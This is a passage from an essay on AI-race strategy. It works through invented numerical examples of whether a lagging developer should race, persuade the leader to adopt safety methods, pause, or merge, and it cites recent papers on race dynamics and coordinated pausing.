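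B can reduce the danger by demanding more than money before it stops, such as seats on A's board, a veto over military uses, or a rule that A can't deploy its most powerful system without approval from an outside body. Two states could put the finished system under joint control. A would have to accept these limits while it still needed B's cooperation, and B would have to make sure A couldn't ignore them after winning.

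## Comparing the options with numbers

Whether B should race, persuade A or stop depends on B's chance of winning, how much B minds A winning, and how A would respond. The calculation below combines these three factors. All its numbers are invented, so the results help show which facts matter most, but they don't estimate the real risks.

As before, a safe victory by B is worth 1 to B, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by A is worth *v*, which is 1 minus B's enmity.

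### Racing or persuading

Suppose B can either race A for first place or give up the race and try to persuade A to adopt some safety methods. If B races, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and whoever wins has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. If B chooses persuasion, A is certain to win. A then has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it adopts the methods and a 30 percent chance if it refuses. The risk is lower than in a race even if A refuses, because A hurries less without a close rival.

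| | B wins safely | A wins safely | Disaster | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B races | 12% | 48% | 40% | 0.12 + 0.48*v* |
| B persuades and A adopts the methods | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.9*v* |
| B persuades and A refuses | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.7*v* |

Let *q* be the chance that A adopts the methods. Persuading is then worth *v* × (0.7 + 0.2*q*), and racing is worth 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8*v*), or 0.12 + 0.48*v*. Racing is better if

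0.12 + 0.48*v* > *v* × (0.7 + 0.2*q*),

which simplifies to

*v* < 0.12 / (0.22 + 0.2*q*).

If A is certain to refuse, B should race only if *v* is below about 0.55. The limit falls to 0.38 if there is an even chance that A will adopt the methods, and to 0.29 if A is certain to adopt them.

At an enmity of 0.5, *v* is also 0.5 and racing is worth 0.36. Persuading is worth 0.35 if A refuses and 0.45 if A agrees, so B should choose persuasion if its chance of success is above 10 percent. Such a small chance is enough because B makes the world safer by leaving the race, even if A ignores its advice.

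### If A rushes anyway

Now suppose A goes just as fast after B stops. If A refuses the methods, the chance of disaster is then 40 percent instead of 30. Persuading is worth *v* × (0.6 + 0.3*q*), and racing is better if

*v* < 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.3*q*).

| Chance that A adopts the methods | Limit on *v* if A slows down when B stops | Limit on *v* if A rushes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
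| 50% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

B should race if *v* is below the limit. If A rushes anyway and is certain to refuse, B should therefore race whenever it prefers its own victory to A's, even slightly. When *v* is 0.5, persuasion now needs a 40 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent.

This assumption matters so much because it determines how much racing raises the chance of disaster. Racing gives B a 12 percent chance of replacing A's safe victory with its own, which is worth 0.12 × (1 − *v*). B's expected loss from racing is *v* multiplied by the increase in the chance of disaster. When A is certain to refuse, that increase is 10 percentage points if A would have slowed down and zero if it would have rushed anyway. In the second case, B would give up its chance of winning by not racing, without making disaster any less likely.

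The gain from racing can still be tiny. At a *v* of 0.95 it is 0.006, and a just over 2 percent chance of persuading A is enough to cancel it. The result also assumes B's system would be as safe as A's. If B had a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster when it won, and A still had a 40 percent chance, B should race only if *v* was below 0.67, even if A rushed anyway and refused all advice.

The result is similar if A is careful whatever B does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading state that is so afraid of disaster, and so likely to win, that it pauses while the lagging state keeps racing. Suppose A's risk is 30 percent whether or not B races, and B's is 40 percent. If A is certain to refuse any further measures, B should race if *v* is below 0.86. So B needs to know both how careful A is now and whether B's own choice changes that.

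A's response probably depends on how dangerous A thinks the technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly concludes that if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a developer whose rival has stopped should stop too once the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. Good evidence of danger could therefore help B by making A more likely to adopt the methods and to slow down when B does.

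Public statements by leading developers are only weak evidence of how they would respond. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. But B can offer only its own pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI development. He was reacting to an accident at his own company, not to a rival's restraint.

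### B's chance of winning

If B's chance of winning is *w* and A slows down when B stops, the rule becomes

*v* < 0.6*w* / (0.6*w* + 0.1 + 0.2*q*).

| B's chance of winning | Limit on *v* if A is certain to refuse | Limit if there is an even chance that A adopts the methods | Limit if A is certain to adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

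With a 5 percent chance of winning, B should race only if it would find A's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. But if A rushes anyway and is certain to refuse, the limit stays at 1 no matter how low B's chances of winning are.

The table keeps the risk of disaster fixed, but B might improve its chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. Suppose this doubled its chance of winning to 40 percent but raised the chance of disaster from 40 to 55 percent. At a *v* of 0.5, the value of racing would fall from 0.36 to 0.315. Cutting corners would help B only if *v* was below about 0.29. So even if B has good reason to race, it may do better to race carefully.

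### Which options B can combine

B can keep racing and still try to make A safer. Suppose the chance of disaster in a race would fall from 40 to 30 percent if A adopted B's methods. At a *v* of 0.5, racing is worth 0.36 if A refuses the methods and 0.42 if it adopts them.

If B is racing, its warnings are unlikely to add much, because A will suspect that B wants to slow A down. If that suspicion leaves only a 10 percent chance that A will listen, racing and warning together are worth 0.366. Sharing a tool requires less trust from A, because A can test the tool for itself. If there is a 50 percent chance that A will adopt it, racing while sharing the tool is worth 0.39.

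Leaving the race to persuade A, again with an even chance of success, is worth 0.40 if A slows down and 0.375 if it rushes anyway. Sharing tools from inside the race is therefore slightly worse than leaving if B's exit would calm A, and slightly better if it would not. (This ignores any risk compensation by A.)

A pause and a merger are harder to combine with racing because they are hard to undo. B could recover from a pause of a few weeks, but after a year it might have lost its best researchers and its customers. After a merger, A would control B's staff, chips and research. If B used sabotage, it would lose the trust that its warnings and tools depend on.

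Tan cites the standard result in investment theory that a costly, irreversible step is worth delaying if it may turn out to be a mistake. This is a reason for B to leave a merger until late.

### An order for trying them

B could begin by sharing tests and tools while it continues to race. B gives up little by doing this and gets some evidence about A. If A runs a test, publishes the result and delays a release to fix a fault, B should raise its estimate of *q*. If A ignores a tool that would save it time, B should lower the estimate, unless the tool doesn't work on A's system.

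B could then ask for one specific measure, such as two more weeks of testing before A's next release. The release date would be better evidence of A's cooperation than a public statement of support. If A refuses, B should find out why. Better evidence might persuade A if it doubts the danger, and if A is afraid of being overtaken, it might agree if B slowed down too.

Next, B could slow down for a few weeks and invite A to do the same. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a short delay may hurt a lagging Chinese company less than a leading American one. It compares this with the SALT arms talks, where the Soviet Union was slightly behind in delivery systems but still preferred a freeze to an unlimited race. One company also has to slow down first. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped, each would rather wait until the other has stopped.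 B can go first without much risk if its slowdown is short and easy to reverse.

B should watch how much computing power A puts into training and internal research, because A could delay a release and still work at full speed. Outside evaluators could check A's use of computing power for B and B's slowdown for A.

The trial would help B find out whether A would rush anyway. Suppose *v* is 0.5, *q* is 25 percent, and B thinks A is equally likely to slow down or rush. Racing is worth 0.36. Leaving the race is worth 0.375 if A slows down and about 0.338 if it doesn't, an average of about 0.356, so without a trial racing is slightly better for B. After a trial, B could leave the race if A had slowed down and resume racing if it had not. Even if the lost weeks cut B's chance of winning from 20 to 16 percent, this plan would be worth about 0.362 on average, slightly more than racing from the start.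 If they cut it below 15 percent, B should skip the trial. These figures assume that the trial is reliable, but A might slow down for a few weeks just to get B to stop for good.

If A slows down, B could offer a longer pause, with inspections and with notice before either side restarts. They could also agree in advance on what would trigger further pauses. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and that other developers be notified and stop related work too. If A and B are companies, such an agreement might need approval under competition law.

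A long pause needs regular reviews. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, partly because it has fewer new discoveries to copy. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months because its computing power would have kept growing, so A would have less time to respond if B cheated. With the paper's assumed monitoring costs, an agreement can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. B should expect A to ask for stricter inspection as the pause goes on. If A refuses to accept the same inspection, B should treat that as a reason to prepare to restart.

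B should not merge or sell its chips until A has kept a smaller promise, but it should start negotiating while it still has a realistic chance of winning. Before signing, B should check that A's safety commitments and its own share of control are legally binding.

If A keeps rushing through the trial, B should compare its *v* with the limits for an A that rushes anyway. If *v* is below the limit, B's best choice is to race and keep sharing tools. If *v* is above it, B can leave the race and spend its money on safety research and campaigning for laws that would bind A. In either case, B should reconsider if A has an accident, changes its leadership or falls behind another developer.

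### Other developers, mistakes and bias

The calculation includes only two developers. If a third, C, is close behind B, A may have to keep rushing after B stops, and C may gain B's chance of winning. Suppose C gains all of B's 20 percent chance, and a safe victory is worth 0.2 to B if C wins and 0.5 if A wins. If the chance of disaster stays at 40 percent, leaving the race is worth only 0.264 to B, compared with 0.36 for racing.

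Having more rivals can also change how they respond to one lab's restraint. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab that avoids disaster keeps its basic business, and the winner also gets a prize. When labs that are level start to separate, one lab's restraint makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times the value of each lab's basic business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

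Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. B may then be unable to change the race much by itself, and would do better to seek a law or an agreement that covers everyone.

B may also be wrong about its position. If it is only uncertain, it can use its average estimate of *w*, because the value of racing rises linearly with the chance of winning. A consistent error is more harmful. If B thinks its chance is 20 percent but it is level with A at 50 percent, then with an even chance of persuading A, B would set the limit on *v* at 0.38 when it should be 0.60. B might then give up a race it had good reason to continue.

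The value of *v* is even harder to estimate fairly. Lawfare points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Suppose the fair value of *v* is 0.5 but B puts it at 0.35, and there is an even chance of persuading an A that would slow down. B will race and get 0.36, when trying to persuade A would have given it 0.40.

B can also get *v* wrong by misjudging how bad a disaster would be. Suppose B's victory is worth 1 on some other scale, A's victory is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Shifting the scale so that a disaster is worth 0 gives

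*v* = *C* / (1 + *C*).

If B gets nothing from A's victory, *v* is 0.5 when a disaster is as bad as B's winning is good, and 0.9 when a disaster is nine times as bad. A developer that compares only the two victories, and ignores how much worse a disaster would be, will therefore set *v* too low and race too readily. B could ask people who would gain nothing from its victory to estimate *v*, and do so before it knows which answer would favour racing.
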